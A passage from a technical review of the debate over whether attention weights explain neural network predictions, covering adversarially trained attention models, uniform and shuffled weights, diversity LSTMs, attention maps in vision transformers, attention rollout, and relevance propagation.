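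### Ordinary variation between training runs

Jain and Wallace measured how far adversarial attention weights can diverge from a model's own, but not how much the weights vary when the same model is retrained. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models from different random seeds, which set the initial parameters, and compared their attention maps with those of the base model. The maps were surprisingly stable on SST but varied a great deal on the hospital notes without diabetes. A new seed alone can produce a very different map for these notes, so the adversarial maps that Jain and Wallace found for them look less impressive.

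The same result can count against attention as an explanation. By the talk's second condition, attention may be a bad explanation if trained models can make similar predictions with different attention weights, and the models from different seeds seem to do this on the negative notes. But each model may have relied on different words, in which case their different attention maps could all be faithful. The seed experiment cannot settle this because it records the attention weights, not which words each model relied on.

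### A whole model as the adversary

To meet their own objection, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete model as the adversary. They started from an ordinary base model $b$ and trained a second model $a$ to reproduce its predictions with attention weights as different as possible. The loss for each text is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

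Training reduces the loss either by bringing the predictions closer together or by pushing the attention maps further apart, and $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two. With $\lambda = 0.0008$, an increase of 1 in the KL divergence offsets a change of 0.0008 in the prediction, which is less than a tenth of a percentage point. The loss does not include the correct labels, so the adversary only learns to imitate the base model.

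On IMDB, this value of $\lambda$ produced an adversary with an F1 of 0.906, slightly above the base model's 0.902. The average JSD between the two models' maps was 0.405, and the average change in prediction was 0.014. Moving 58% of the weight to words that previously had none, and leaving the rest in place, would give a JSD of about 0.40. So a trained model can reach nearly the same predictions with a very different map, which answers the objection that no such model could be trained.

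But the trained adversary is more constrained than the original search. Wiegreffe and Pinter show this with the review "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch". The base model, the original search and the trained adversary all rate it positive with a score above 0.998. The original search put all the weight on one arbitrary word. The trained adversary could diverge only partly from the base model's attention map, and several words kept weights above 0.1.

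Repeating the training with different values of $\lambda$ gives a curve of the TVD between the predictions against the JSD between the maps. If the curve rises steeply at the start, even a modest change to the map keeps the model from matching the original predictions, which supports attention as a faithful explanation. If it stays flat until the maps are far apart, the map can change a lot with almost no effect on the predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter call the first shape concave and the second convex.

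The IMDB figures trace a convex curve:

| $\lambda$ | JSD between maps | TVD between predictions | F1 of adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.043 | 0.011 | 0.906 |
| 0.0004 | 0.202 | 0.015 | 0.906 |
| 0.0008 | 0.405 | 0.014 | 0.906 |
| 0.001 | 0.615 | 0.022 | 0.905 |
| 0.005 | 0.691 | 0.038 | 0.888 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that most of their curves have this shape and that this supports the claim that attention weights are easy to manipulate, but they dispute how easy. On the same axes, the results of the original search lie well below the curves, so altering the weights separately for each text makes them look more flexible than they do under any of the trained adversaries.

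The tasks differ considerably. On SST, the attention maps can move apart almost without limit while the predictions barely change. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.00052 to 0.000525 increased the average JSD from 0.150 to 0.514 while the TVD stayed at 0.036, and uniform weights did better than the trained adversaries. The notes of patients with diabetes are at the other extreme, with a nearly concave curve. Jain and Wallace had found the same exception with their search.

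The height of a curve matters as well as its shape. In 2023 Sarthak Jain and Sarah Wiegreffe, who came from opposite sides of the dispute, gave a joint talk, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*, in which they offered a second, less favourable reading of even a steep curve. On this reading, a steep curve does not support attention as a faithful explanation either, because the differences in prediction are small throughout and the variation between seeds is high. The IMDB figures fit this reading. With $\lambda = 0$ the adversary only had to copy the base model's predictions, and it still missed them by 0.011 on average. Moving the attention map to a JSD of 0.405 added just 0.003 to that error.

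Neely and Schouten suggest treating a model's need for attention as a matter of degree. If they are right, the more performance a model loses without attention, the harder it should be to find a good adversary. Wiegreffe and Pinter's full results allow a rough check. For each task, the last column below compares the adversary trained with the smallest $\lambda$ that pushed the average JSD above 0.6 to one trained only to copy.

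| Task | F1 lost with uniform weights | F1 lost by a distant adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.069 | 0.089 |
| Anaemia | 0.039 | 0.041 |
| IMDB | 0.023 | 0.001 |
| SST | 0.009 | 0.001 |

The tasks fall in the predicted order, although there are only four of them. Using very different attention maps reduced performance on the two medical tasks, where attention contributed most, but made almost no difference on the film reviews. The drop also appeared only when the maps were far apart. On the anaemia task, an adversary with a JSD of 0.576 lost no performance, but one with a JSD of 0.666 did.

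Researchers describe such results differently partly because they emphasize different things. Neely and Schouten point out that another group built similar adversaries and concluded that attention weights are easy to manipulate, whereas Wiegreffe and Pinter stressed that trained attention captures something an adversary cannot easily replace. Wiegreffe and Pinter's evidence for this comes from a different experiment.

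### Using the weights to guide a simpler model

Wiegreffe and Pinter reasoned that if adversarial weights are a real alternative to the original ones, they should be just as useful elsewhere. They built a simpler classifier without an LSTM, in which a small layer turns each word into a vector without access to its neighbours. The vector for word $t$ is

$$h_t = \tanh(W e_t + b)$$

where $e_t$ is the numerical representation of the word and $W$ and $b$ are learned. The attention weights for these vectors come from outside, already computed for each text, and stay fixed in both training and testing. Only the rest of the classifier learns. For comparison, they also let the simple model learn its own attention. The table gives F1 for each source of weights.

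| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Base LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four tasks, the simple model did better with the LSTM's attention weights than with uniform weights or weights it learned itself. The gain over uniform weights was largest for diabetes, where the notes average 1,858 words and uniform weighting dilutes the few that matter. On IMDB, the simple model with the LSTM's weights did about as well as the LSTM itself. Arbitrary weights could not have produced these results.

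The adversary's weights did badly on IMDB, SST and diabetes. They scored 0.700 on IMDB and 0.592 on SST, which is much worse than uniform weights and close to useless, since a classifier that called every text positive would score about 0.67 on either. These weights come from adversaries trained with $\lambda = 0.001$, which are more extreme than the IMDB adversary with a JSD of 0.405. The diabetes result is the least informative of the three because that adversary was itself a poor model, with an F1 of 0.690.

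Anaemia is the exception, because the adversary's weights were as good a guide there as the base model's (0.932 against 0.931). Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the task, which has more positive than negative examples and probably a handful of telltale words in each positive note, making it hard to move attention away from the helpful words. They also note that the adversary's maps were closer to the base model's than on the other tasks, with a JSD of about 0.58 compared with more than 0.61, but that gap is small, and 0.58 is still over 80% of the maximum. It seems more likely that these long notes contain several words that are equally good evidence. The anaemia adversary still meets Wiegreffe and Pinter's criterion for a true alternative, since a quite different map proved equally useful.

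The experiment probably provides little evidence about faithfulness. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the weights "encode some measure of token importance which is not model-dependent". But a faithful explanation has to depend on the model, because it should identify what this particular LSTM relied on. The word "waste" is good evidence of a bad review for almost any classifier, so weights that highlight it will help a second classifier whether or not the first one used the word.

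The weights may also carry information about the class, because the LSTM computes them after reading the whole text. For example, an LSTM could put all its attention on "the" in negative reviews and on "a" in positive ones. The simple classifier would soon learn to associate each word with its class and would score perfectly, though neither word is a reason for the label. Nothing suggests that the real models behave like this, but the test would not detect one that did.

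Faithful weights could also fail the test. Suppose the LSTM has gathered the evidence from "not good" into its vector for "movie", and the classifier relies on that vector. A high weight on "movie" then correctly describes what happens at the attention layer, but it is useless to the simple classifier, which sees only the word "movie". This may have happened with the IMDB adversary, which scored 0.905 with its own encoder but whose weights were nearly useless without it.

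Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, similarly conclude that the guide experiment weakens the claim that attention is not explanation but does not show that attention is an explanation. In their own experiments, they grouped the vectors entering the attention layer by attention rank, putting the highest-weighted vector from each text in one group, the second-highest in another, and so on. They then estimated the mutual information between each group and the model's output, which is how much knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the prediction. With a BiLSTM and additive attention, higher-ranked vectors tended to be more informative, and this remained true under adversarial training.

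Wen and colleagues take this as encouraging, but it is better evidence that attention selects informative vectors than that it identifies important words. If an adversary shifts attention to other positions and the vectors there turn out to be the informative ones, the encoder may have moved the evidence there. A heatmap drawn over the original words would then be misleading, even though the attention layer was selecting the right vectors.

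The guide experiment does provide a practical check. On IMDB, the base model and the adversary make almost the same predictions with almost the same accuracy, so a researcher couldn't tell from either measure that the adversary's heatmap marks uninformative words. The guide test easily distinguishes the two. A poor result is a good reason to distrust a heatmap over words, but a good result doesn't establish that the model used the words the heatmap highlights.

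### The exchange and the common ground

Before their reply appeared as a paper, Wiegreffe and Pinter set out their case in a blog post, and a second post answered it. According to Jain and Wiegreffe's joint talk, the first post also criticised the correlation experiments, arguing that rank correlation is not always appropriate and that the study lacked baselines. The second post addressed the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out and the noise from unimportant words. By the time the paper came out, Wiegreffe and Pinter no longer contested the correlation experiments.

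On the adversarial weights, the reply agreed that the basic unit is the attention model, not a single heatmap, but asked why researchers then show heatmaps for a handful of examples. It also agreed that a prediction can have several valid causes, but asked whether attention shows which of them the model used. Neither the trained adversary nor the guide experiment answers that question.

Jain and Wallace then revised their paper, adding similar concessions and thanking Wiegreffe and Pinter for their comments. Wiegreffe and Pinter thanked Jain and Wallace for releasing the code, which had let them repeat the experiments quickly.

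Both sides also agreed that heatmaps can mislead when the encoder mixes information between words. *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, Wiegreffe and Pinter's plain-language account of their work, gives the example of a vector at the word "movie" that comes 80% from "movie" and 20% from "the" and "good".

Jain and Wiegreffe gave their joint talk in 2023 at a workshop whose organisers had asked researchers with conflicting findings to reflect on them together, as one organiser recounts in *The Big Picture of AI Research* (NLP News). By then they had worked together on a system that selects an explanation by applying a threshold to attention, then classifies. They told the workshop that both sides had wanted faithful explanations of individual predictions, and that both had found adversarial weights, with varying success. They agreed that different valid experiments can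 lead to different views of what a model's internal numbers are worth, and concluded that attention in LSTMs can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions, which depend on the dataset and the model.

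## The view that the answer depends on the task and the model

In 2019, the first year of the dispute, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues took a position similar to the one Jain and Wiegreffe took jointly in 2023. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, they observed that most of the evidence against attention as explanation came from classifying a single text, a task for which a model may hardly need attention. They argued that the weights do explain predictions when a model has to compare two texts, as in question answering, or produce one text from another, as in translation. Their experiments show that these models depend much more on attention than single-text classifiers do, but are weaker evidence that the weights identify the words behind a prediction.

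### Attention as a gate

When the input is a single text, additive attention in these recurrent models scores each token from its own encoder vector:

$$\phi(h_i) = c^{\top}\tanh(W h_i + b)$$

After training, $W$, $b$ and $c$ are the same for every text. Vashishth and colleagues show that this amounts to a gating unit, which multiplies a signal by numbers that the network computes from that same signal:

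$$h(X) = f(X) \odot \sigma(g(X))$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\sigma$ maps each value to between 0 and 1. The gate becomes attention if $f(X) = X$, $g(X) = c^{\top}\tanh(WX + b)$, and a softmax replaces $\sigma$. They conclude that such weights do not reflect the reasoning behind a prediction.

With two texts, the score also depends on a vector $h^y$ that represents the whole of the second text:

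$$\phi(h_i^x, h^y) = c^{\top}\tanh(W_1 h_i^x + W_2 h^y)$$

The same word can now have a high weight for one question and a low weight for another, so attention can no longer be reduced to a gate.

The algebra is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. A nearly closed gate keeps a token's vector out of the classifier, whatever we call the mechanism. The gates inside an LSTM also depend on a second vector, the network's previous state, so a mechanism can depend on another input and still be a gate. The proposition is more useful as a reason to expect attention to matter less when there is only one input text.

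### Uniform and shuffled weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models with uniform attention weights on single-text tasks. Vashishth and colleagues extended the test to pairs of texts and to translation, and they also altered the attention weights of trained models without retraining them. The table gives accuracy in percent and the points lost under each change. For translation, it gives BLEU, which scores overlap with reference translations from 0 to 100.

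| Task | Learned weights | Uniform, retrained | Uniform at test time only | Shuffled at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences (SST) | 83.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| News topics (AG News) | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| Sentence inference (SNLI) | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| Sentence inference (MultiNLI) | 61.1 | −26.6 | −28.7 | −27.6 |
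| Questions on CNN articles | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| bAbI, one supporting fact | 96.1 | −44.4 | −63.4 | −67.8 |
| Translation (Multi30k) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

Training with uniform weights costs about half a point on the single-text tasks and 41.8 points on SNLI.

The test-time results show that some models rely on the attention weights they learned, even when the task involves only one text, which retraining alone cannot establish. On IMDB and Yelp, a model trained with uniform weights loses less than a point, but one that learned its weights loses 6.3 points when they are made uniform at test time.

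### How the second text reaches the classifier

The design of the model accounts for most of the large drop on SNLI. Each SNLI example pairs a premise, which the model takes as true, with a hypothesis, which it has to judge. In the model as Vashishth and colleagues describe it, separate encoders process the two sentences, and the classifier receives only a weighted sum of the premise vectors. The hypothesis affects this sum only through the weights. If all the weights are equal, the sum is the average of the premise vectors, which is the same for every hypothesis, so the classifier has no information about the hypothesis.

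The premise alone barely helps to predict the label. To build SNLI, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, asked each worker to write three hypotheses for a premise, one for each label. Always choosing the most common label scores 34.3% on SNLI, according to Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. Making the weights uniform in effect deleted the hypothesis, and the model scored 33.9% on SNLI and 34.5% on MultiNLI, where the most common label gives about 35%.

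A fairer test would weight the premise words equally but pass the hypothesis to the classifier separately. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it reached 67.0% on SNLI because the workers had left clues, such as negation in contradictions. A model with uniform weights that kept the hypothesis should be able to do at least as well, so it would lose at most about 9 points instead of 42. A rule based on the number of texts is also hard to reconcile with the BiLSTM that Neely and colleagues tested, which hardly needed learned weights even on the inference datasets.

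Translation is better evidence that the weights themselves matter. With uniform weights, the decoder, which writes the translation, still receives the average of the source vectors and the words it has already written, but it can no longer draw on different source words at each step. On Multi30k, a collection of image captions in English and German, the model retrained with uniform weights scored 20.9 BLEU, down from 31.3 with learned weights.

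### Necessary weights and faithful weights

Attention is necessary if a model performs much worse without its learned weights. The weights are faithful if the tokens they rank highest are the ones the prediction depended on. Necessary weights can still give a misleading heatmap, as they do in the SNLI model.

The instructions to SNLI's workers include the example premise "Two dogs are running through a field", which can be paired with two invented hypotheses, "The dogs are moving" and "The dogs are asleep". Most people would point to "running" as the reason to accept the first and reject the second. But the premise vectors are identical in both cases, so if "running" had all the weight both times, the classifier would receive the same vector and give the same answer. To separate the hypotheses, the model has to weight the premise words differently for each, so at least one heatmap must give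 other words enough weight to change the answer. The weights therefore partly encode which hypothesis the model was given. Making them uniform removes that information and reduces accuracy to chance, but this doesn't mean the weights rank the premise words by importance.

Attention agrees with gradients no better on tasks with two texts than on tasks with one. Jain and Wallace's $\tau$ values for SNLI and the CNN questions lie within the range of their single-text results. Mohankumar and colleagues instead used Pearson correlation, which compares the sizes of the scores and is less sensitive to the order of unimportant words. With an ordinary LSTM, they found mean correlations between attention and gradients of 0.43 to 0.80 on eight single-text datasets and 0.16 to 0.58 on six two-text datasets.

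One of those six consists of pairs of questions from Quora, and the model decides whether the two mean the same thing. The second question reaches the classifier only through the attention weights, so the model cannot compare the two without them. Yet the weights correlated at only 0.19 with gradients and −0.06 with Integrated Gradients. This evidence makes it hard to call the weights faithful, although neither measure gives a word's true importance.

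The question-answering results support Vashishth and colleagues somewhat better. They took 100 examples with the original weights and 100 with shuffled weights from both IMDB and bAbI, mixed them, and asked annotators whether the three highest-weighted words were relevant to the prediction. The annotators agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was above 0.8 on both datasets).

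| Examples | Top words judged relevant | Prediction correct |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, original weights | 84% | 91% |
| IMDB, shuffled weights | 12% | 84% |
| bAbI, original weights | 98.5% | 98% |
| bAbI, shuffled weights | 22% | 24% |

The annotators' judgements measure plausibility, so the accuracy figures matter more here. Shuffling made most of the heatmaps meaningless on both tasks, but it ruined the predictions only on bAbI. The answer to a bAbI question is normally a word in the passage. Mohankumar and colleagues found that question-answering models tend to attend to the answer word, and that erasing its vector soon changes the output. In such a model, the highest weight marks something the prediction depended on. The rest of the ranking may be less informative, since the correlation with gradients was only 0.16 and 0.39 on the two harder bAbI tasks. However, the models for those tasks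 got fewer than half of the answers right.

Even in translation, where attention weights are clearly useful, other methods may do better. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, cite a finding by Ding and colleagues that saliency methods, which score each input by its effect on the output, match words with their translations more accurately than attention does. Researchers first drew attention maps to show these matches, though accurate matching is not the same as faithfulness. *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* reports that in classification tasks where the label depends on only part of the input, ordinary training sometimes produced attention models that were accurate but not interpretable.

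### Encoder vectors trained to differ

If the answer depends on the model, a developer may be able to build one whose weights are more informative. Mohankumar and colleagues had traced part of the problem to LSTM vectors that all point in much the same direction, and they tried two ways of separating them. Their orthogonal LSTM subtracts from each new vector $\hat{h}_t$ whatever it shares with the sum $\bar{h}_t$ of the earlier vectors:

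$$h_t = \hat{h}_t - \frac{\hat{h}_t^{\top}\bar{h}_t}{\bar{h}_t^{\top}\bar{h}_t}\,\bar{h}_t$$

Their diversity LSTM keeps the usual architecture and adds a penalty to the training loss. The penalty is $\lambda$ times the conicity of the vectors, which is high when the vectors are alike. On most datasets $\lambda$ was 0.5. The table compares the diversity LSTM with an ordinary one.

| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Conicity | Correlation of attention with gradients |
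|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 81.8 → 80.0 | 0.68 → 0.20 | 0.71 → 0.83 |
| IMDB | 89.5 → 88.5 | 0.69 → 0.08 | 0.80 → 0.89 |
| Yelp | 95.6 → 95.4 | 0.53 → 0.06 | 0.55 → 0.79 |
| Quora question pairs | 78.7 → 78.4 | 0.59 → 0.04 | 0.19 → 0.58 |
| SNLI | 78.2 → 77.0 | 0.56 → 0.12 | 0.58 → 0.51 |
| CNN questions | 63.1 → 58.2 | 0.45 → 0.06 | 0.58 → 0.75 |

Attention in the new models passed more of the 2019 tests. Shuffling the weights changed the predictions substantially, and erasing vectors in order of attention flipped decisions much sooner on several datasets. The heatmaps also looked more sensible. On Yelp, the share of attention on punctuation fell from 28.6% to 3.1%, and annotators preferred the diversity LSTM's heatmap for 72.3% of the reviews.

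The shuffling result is the least surprising, because the penalty almost guarantees it. When the vectors point in different directions, mixing them in different proportions gives different sums. The gradient correlations are more independent evidence, and they rose on every dataset except SNLI.

However, vectors that differ from one another may still carry information about neighbouring words. A simpler explanation for the improvement on the film reviews is that the penalty may have made the LSTM behave more like a model that encodes each word separately. Such a model scored 80.05% on SST and 88.29% on IMDB, almost the same as the diversity LSTM, and Jain and Wallace had already found that attention agrees well with gradients in models of this kind. This can't be the full explanation, since the diversity LSTM did much better than the word-by-word model on question answering, with 58.2% against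 37.4% on the CNN questions.

The improvement also applies only to the retrained model. A hospital could not use that model's heatmaps to explain the decisions of a classifier it already uses.

### One input with self-attention

Vashishth and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a transformer for text, and shuffled its attention weights in one layer after another. Accuracy fell substantially even on the single-text task. They explain that in self-attention each token weights all the tokens by comparing them with itself, so the weights are no longer a fixed preference for certain words, and the argument about gating does not apply. A vision transformer usually takes a single image, but on this account that alone does not put it in the same group as the film reviews.

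The same holds for a ViT, where the weight that one patch gives another depends on both patches, and the CLS token's query changes from layer to layer as the token takes in information from the image. On this view, a ViT belongs with the two-text models, as does a model that attends to an image to answer a question. But shuffling BERT's attention weights is another test of whether a trained network needs attention. It scrambles the exchange of information between tokens throughout the network, and the resulting loss of accuracy doesn't show that the highest-weighted tokens were the important ones. Other studies have found heads in BERT that follow grammatical relations, such as that between a verb and its object. Bibal and colleagues count these findings as explanations of the model as a whole, whereas the dispute is mainly about individual predictions.

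Image classification may not need attention much. Melas-Kyriazi (2021), in *Do You Even Need Attention?*, replaced the attention layers of a ViT with feed-forward layers that mix information across patches with the same parameters for every image. Trained on ImageNet, the base-sized model reached 74.9% accuracy, compared with 77.9% for a ViT and 79.9% for DeiT, which is the same architecture as ViT with a better training recipe. The replacement is less restrictive than uniform weights, because it can still learn which positions to combine. Even so, computing new weights for every image seems to add only 3 to 5 percentage points of accuracy. But as with the IMDB models, an ordinary ViT may still rely heavily on the attention weights it has learned to compute.

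## The position in vision research: attention must be corrected before it explains

Researchers drew attention maps for vision transformers from the beginning, and those who found the maps unsatisfactory tried to correct them. They argue that attention weights leave out too much of a transformer's computation to explain a prediction, but are useful for building an explanation because they show where each token took its information from. This position is closer to the case against attention than it first appears, because one of the corrections uses gradients, which Jain and Wallace had used as a standard for judging attention.

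### Maps in the first vision transformers

Dosovitskiy and colleagues stated that a ViT attends to relevant regions, and supported this with a few "representative" examples and a larger random selection in an appendix. They did not test whether the classification depended on those regions. Their maps also came from attention rollout, so even the first ViT maps were not raw attention.

Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, did show raw attention. They trained ViTs with DINO, a method that needs no labels. Two copies of a network receive different crops of the same photograph. The first copy learns to reproduce the second's output, and the second's parameters are a running average of the first's. After training, the CLS token's attention weights in the last layer trace the outlines of objects. Different heads pick out different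 objects, including a small flag and partly hidden bushes.

To measure this, Caron and colleagues turned each map into a mask by keeping the patches with the largest weights, up to 60% of the total weight. An appendix gives 80% for the same scores, so one figure is presumably a mistake. They compared the masks with the true outlines of objects using Jaccard similarity, which is the area the mask and object share divided by the total area they cover together. The table lists these scores for a small ViT alongside its ImageNet accuracy. For the methods without labels, this is the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the frozen network's output.

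| Training | Jaccard similarity (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 22.0 | – |
| With labels | 27.3 | 79.8 |
| DINO | 45.9 | 77.0 |
| MoCo-v2, without labels | 46.3 | 72.7 |
| SwAV, without labels | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| BYOL, without labels | 47.8 | 71.4 |

The most accurate network has a map hardly more object-shaped than an untrained network's, and BYOL, whose map is the most object-shaped, has the lowest accuracy. One cannot judge from the shape of these maps how well a network classifies or what it uses to do so.

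The network trained with labels does seem to encode where objects are. In another test, Caron and colleagues tracked objects through video by matching the patch tokens' output vectors from frame to frame. With patches of 8 by 8 pixels, the network trained with labels scored 66.0 and DINO scored 69.9. In the attention-mask test, the same two kinds of network scored 23.7 and 44.7. The two tests are not directly comparable, but the much smaller gap in the video test suggests that raw attention is a poor guide to what the tokens encode in the network trained with labels.

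Caron and colleagues claimed that DINO's features contain the layout of a scene. They did not claim that its attention maps explain a classification, and DINO itself does not classify images. Training a classifier on top of the frozen network leaves every attention weight unchanged, so a photograph would produce the same map for a classifier that names the animal in it as for one that decides whether the scene is indoors.

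### Attention rollout, step by step

Rollout came from text research. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, addressed the mixing of information between tokens, a problem in recurrent models that also affects the higher layers of a transformer. They wanted to trace the weights back to the input using only the attention matrices.

They first average the heads of each layer, which gives one matrix $\bar W^{(\ell)}$ per layer. They then account for the skip connection. If a layer adds the attention output to the vectors that entered it, the new vectors are $V + \bar W V = (\bar W + I)V$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Halving the sum makes every row add up to 1 again:

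$$A^{(\ell)} = 0.5\,\bar W^{(\ell)} + 0.5\,I$$

Finally, they multiply the matrices from the last layer down to the first:

$$\text{rollout} = A^{(L)}A^{(L-1)}\cdots A^{(1)}$$

The product adds up the weights of all routes from an input token to an output token, where a route's weight comes from multiplying the attention weights along it.

Suppose a network has two layers and three tokens: CLS, a left patch and a right patch. In the last layer, CLS gives 0.8 of its attention to the left patch and 0.2 to the right, so a raw map would highlight the left patch. In the first layer, the left patch gives 0.8 to the right patch and 0.2 to itself, the right patch attends only to itself, and CLS gives 0.2 to itself and 0.4 to each patch. With the skip connections included, the CLS row of the last layer is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), and the rows of the first layer are (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), (0, 0.6, 0.4) and (0, 0,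 1). Rollout then gives the left patch $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.34$ and the right patch $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.36$. The right patch scores slightly higher because much of what CLS collected from the left patch had come from the right.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer transformer that reads a sentence up to the verb and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and ranked the words by how much the prediction changed. They then compared the attention rankings with this ranking and with gradients. The table gives the mean Spearman correlation, another measure of agreement between rankings, over 2,000 sentences. Attention flow, their alternative to rollout, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the most that could flow from each word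 to the output.

| Compared with | Raw attention, first layer | Raw attention, last layer | Rollout | Attention flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing words | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Gradients | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Rollout agrees with word replacement much better than the last layer's raw weights do, but barely better than the first layer's, where each vector still mainly represents its own word. So most of the gain comes from undoing the mixing of information between words. The gain nearly disappeared on DistilBERT, the small transformer that Neely and colleagues also tested. Over 100 film review sentences, the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, with standard deviations of about 0.2.

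Flow did slightly better overall but requires much more computation. Abnar and Zuidema's formulas have computation growing with $d n^2$ for rollout and $d^2 n^4$ for flow, where $d$ is the number of layers and $n$ the number of tokens. For ViT-Base, with 12 layers and 197 tokens, the second expression is about 466,000 times the first, which helps explain why vision researchers adopted rollout instead.

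Abnar and Zuidema warn that both methods make many simplifying assumptions. Rollout gives the skip connection half the weight in every layer, regardless of the vectors' sizes. It also ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward networks. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses "information flow" only for what the rollout matrix encodes, not for what happens to the hidden vectors.

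### The same map for every class

Rollout also ignores the classifier, so it cannot distinguish words that support a prediction from words that count against it. One of Abnar and Zuidema's sentences begins with "the article on" and stops at "systems", just before the verb. The model correctly predicts a singular verb, and rollout gives high weights to both "article" and "systems", even though "systems" is plural and so seems to be evidence against the prediction.

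A central objection in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) is that raw attention and rollout produce the same map for every class. A ViT trained on ImageNet computes all 1,000 class scores from a single CLS vector, and the attention weights are already fixed by then. If a photograph contains a cat and a dog, the map meant to explain the "cat" score is also the map for "dog" and for absent classes such as "teapot".

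A two-head example shows the problem and the repair. One head attends mostly to the cat patch and the other mostly to the dog patch. The gradient of the cat score with respect to the attention weights is 0 for CLS, 1 for the cat patch and −0.5 for the dog patch, so more attention to the dog patch lowers the cat score. Both heads have the same gradient here for simplicity, but in a real network each head has its own.

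| | CLS | Cat patch | Dog patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Head 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Mean of the heads, for any class | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Head 1 times cat gradient | 0 | 0.8 | −0.05 |
| Head 2 times cat gradient | 0 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Mean after dropping negatives, for "cat" | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |

Averaging the raw weights gives the cat and the dog 0.45 each. Multiplying the weights by the gradient, dropping negative values and then averaging leaves only the cat. With a dog gradient of (0, −0.5, 1), the same steps would leave (0, 0, 0.45).

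In the two-class text models of 2019, the same multiplication gives each token's exact contribution to the score. Using a map that ignores the class caused fewer problems there, because evidence against one class is evidence for the other. With 1,000 classes, a patch can strongly affect the model's output but be unrelated to the class in question.

Dropping the negative values loses information, however. The dog lowers the cat score, but the corrected map gives it zero, just as it would a patch of blank wall, so the map can't help a user who wants to know why the model was unsure about the cat. Dropping negatives before averaging also prevents heads from cancelling each other out. A patch with +0.5 in one head and −0.5 in another ends up with 0.25, even though its contributions add up to zero. Chefer and colleagues criticise rollout for giving high scores to tokens whose contributions should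 have cancelled, but this part of their method can do the same.

### Relevance propagation and the full method

The example multiplied the gradient by the attention weight itself. Chefer and colleagues instead multiply it by the weight's relevance, which they calculate by working backwards through the whole network. They consider it "myopic" to reduce a self-attention head to its attention weights, because that ignores the values the head combines and all the other layers.

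The calculation is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method that did better than gradient heatmaps in Samek and colleagues' tests. It begins at the output, with a relevance of 1 for the chosen class and 0 for all others. Each unit then passes its relevance back to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{x_j w_{ji}}{\sum_{j'} x_{j'} w_{j'i}}\,R_i$$

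Here $x_j$ is an input and $w_{ji}$ is the weight connecting it to unit $i$. The standard rule assumes that no $x_j$ is negative, but inputs in transformers can be, so Chefer and colleagues include only the non-negative products $x_j w_{ji}$. If three inputs contribute 3, 1 and −2 to a unit with a relevance of 0.4, they receive relevances of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.

In a self-attention head, this principle gives the weight $A_{ij}$, with which token $i$ draws on token $j$, the relevance

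$$R^{A}_{ij} = A_{ij}\sum_l \frac{v_{jl}}{\sum_k A_{ik}v_{kl}}\,R_{il}$$

where $v_{jl}$ is entry $l$ of token $j$'s value vector and $R_{il}$ is the relevance of entry $l$ in the head's output for token $i$. The attention weight is still a factor, but its relevance now depends on how much of the output the value vector supplied and how much that output mattered later. This repairs two of the defects of raw attention. A large weight on a value vector close to zero no longer counts for much, and the feed-forward layers and the classifier affect the result.

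Two operations in a transformer cause problems for the rule that distributes relevance. When a head multiplies its attention weights by its values, the rule assigns the full relevance to both, so the total doubles. In a skip connection, the total stays the same but the parts can become very large. If the branches have values of 101 and −100, their sum is 1, and a relevance of 1 splits into 101 and −100. Chefer and colleagues therefore rescale the two parts in proportion to their absolute sizes. The branches in this example then get about 0.502 and 0.498, and the total relevance remains 1 in every layer.

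The full method combines the relevance with the gradient. For each layer $\ell$,

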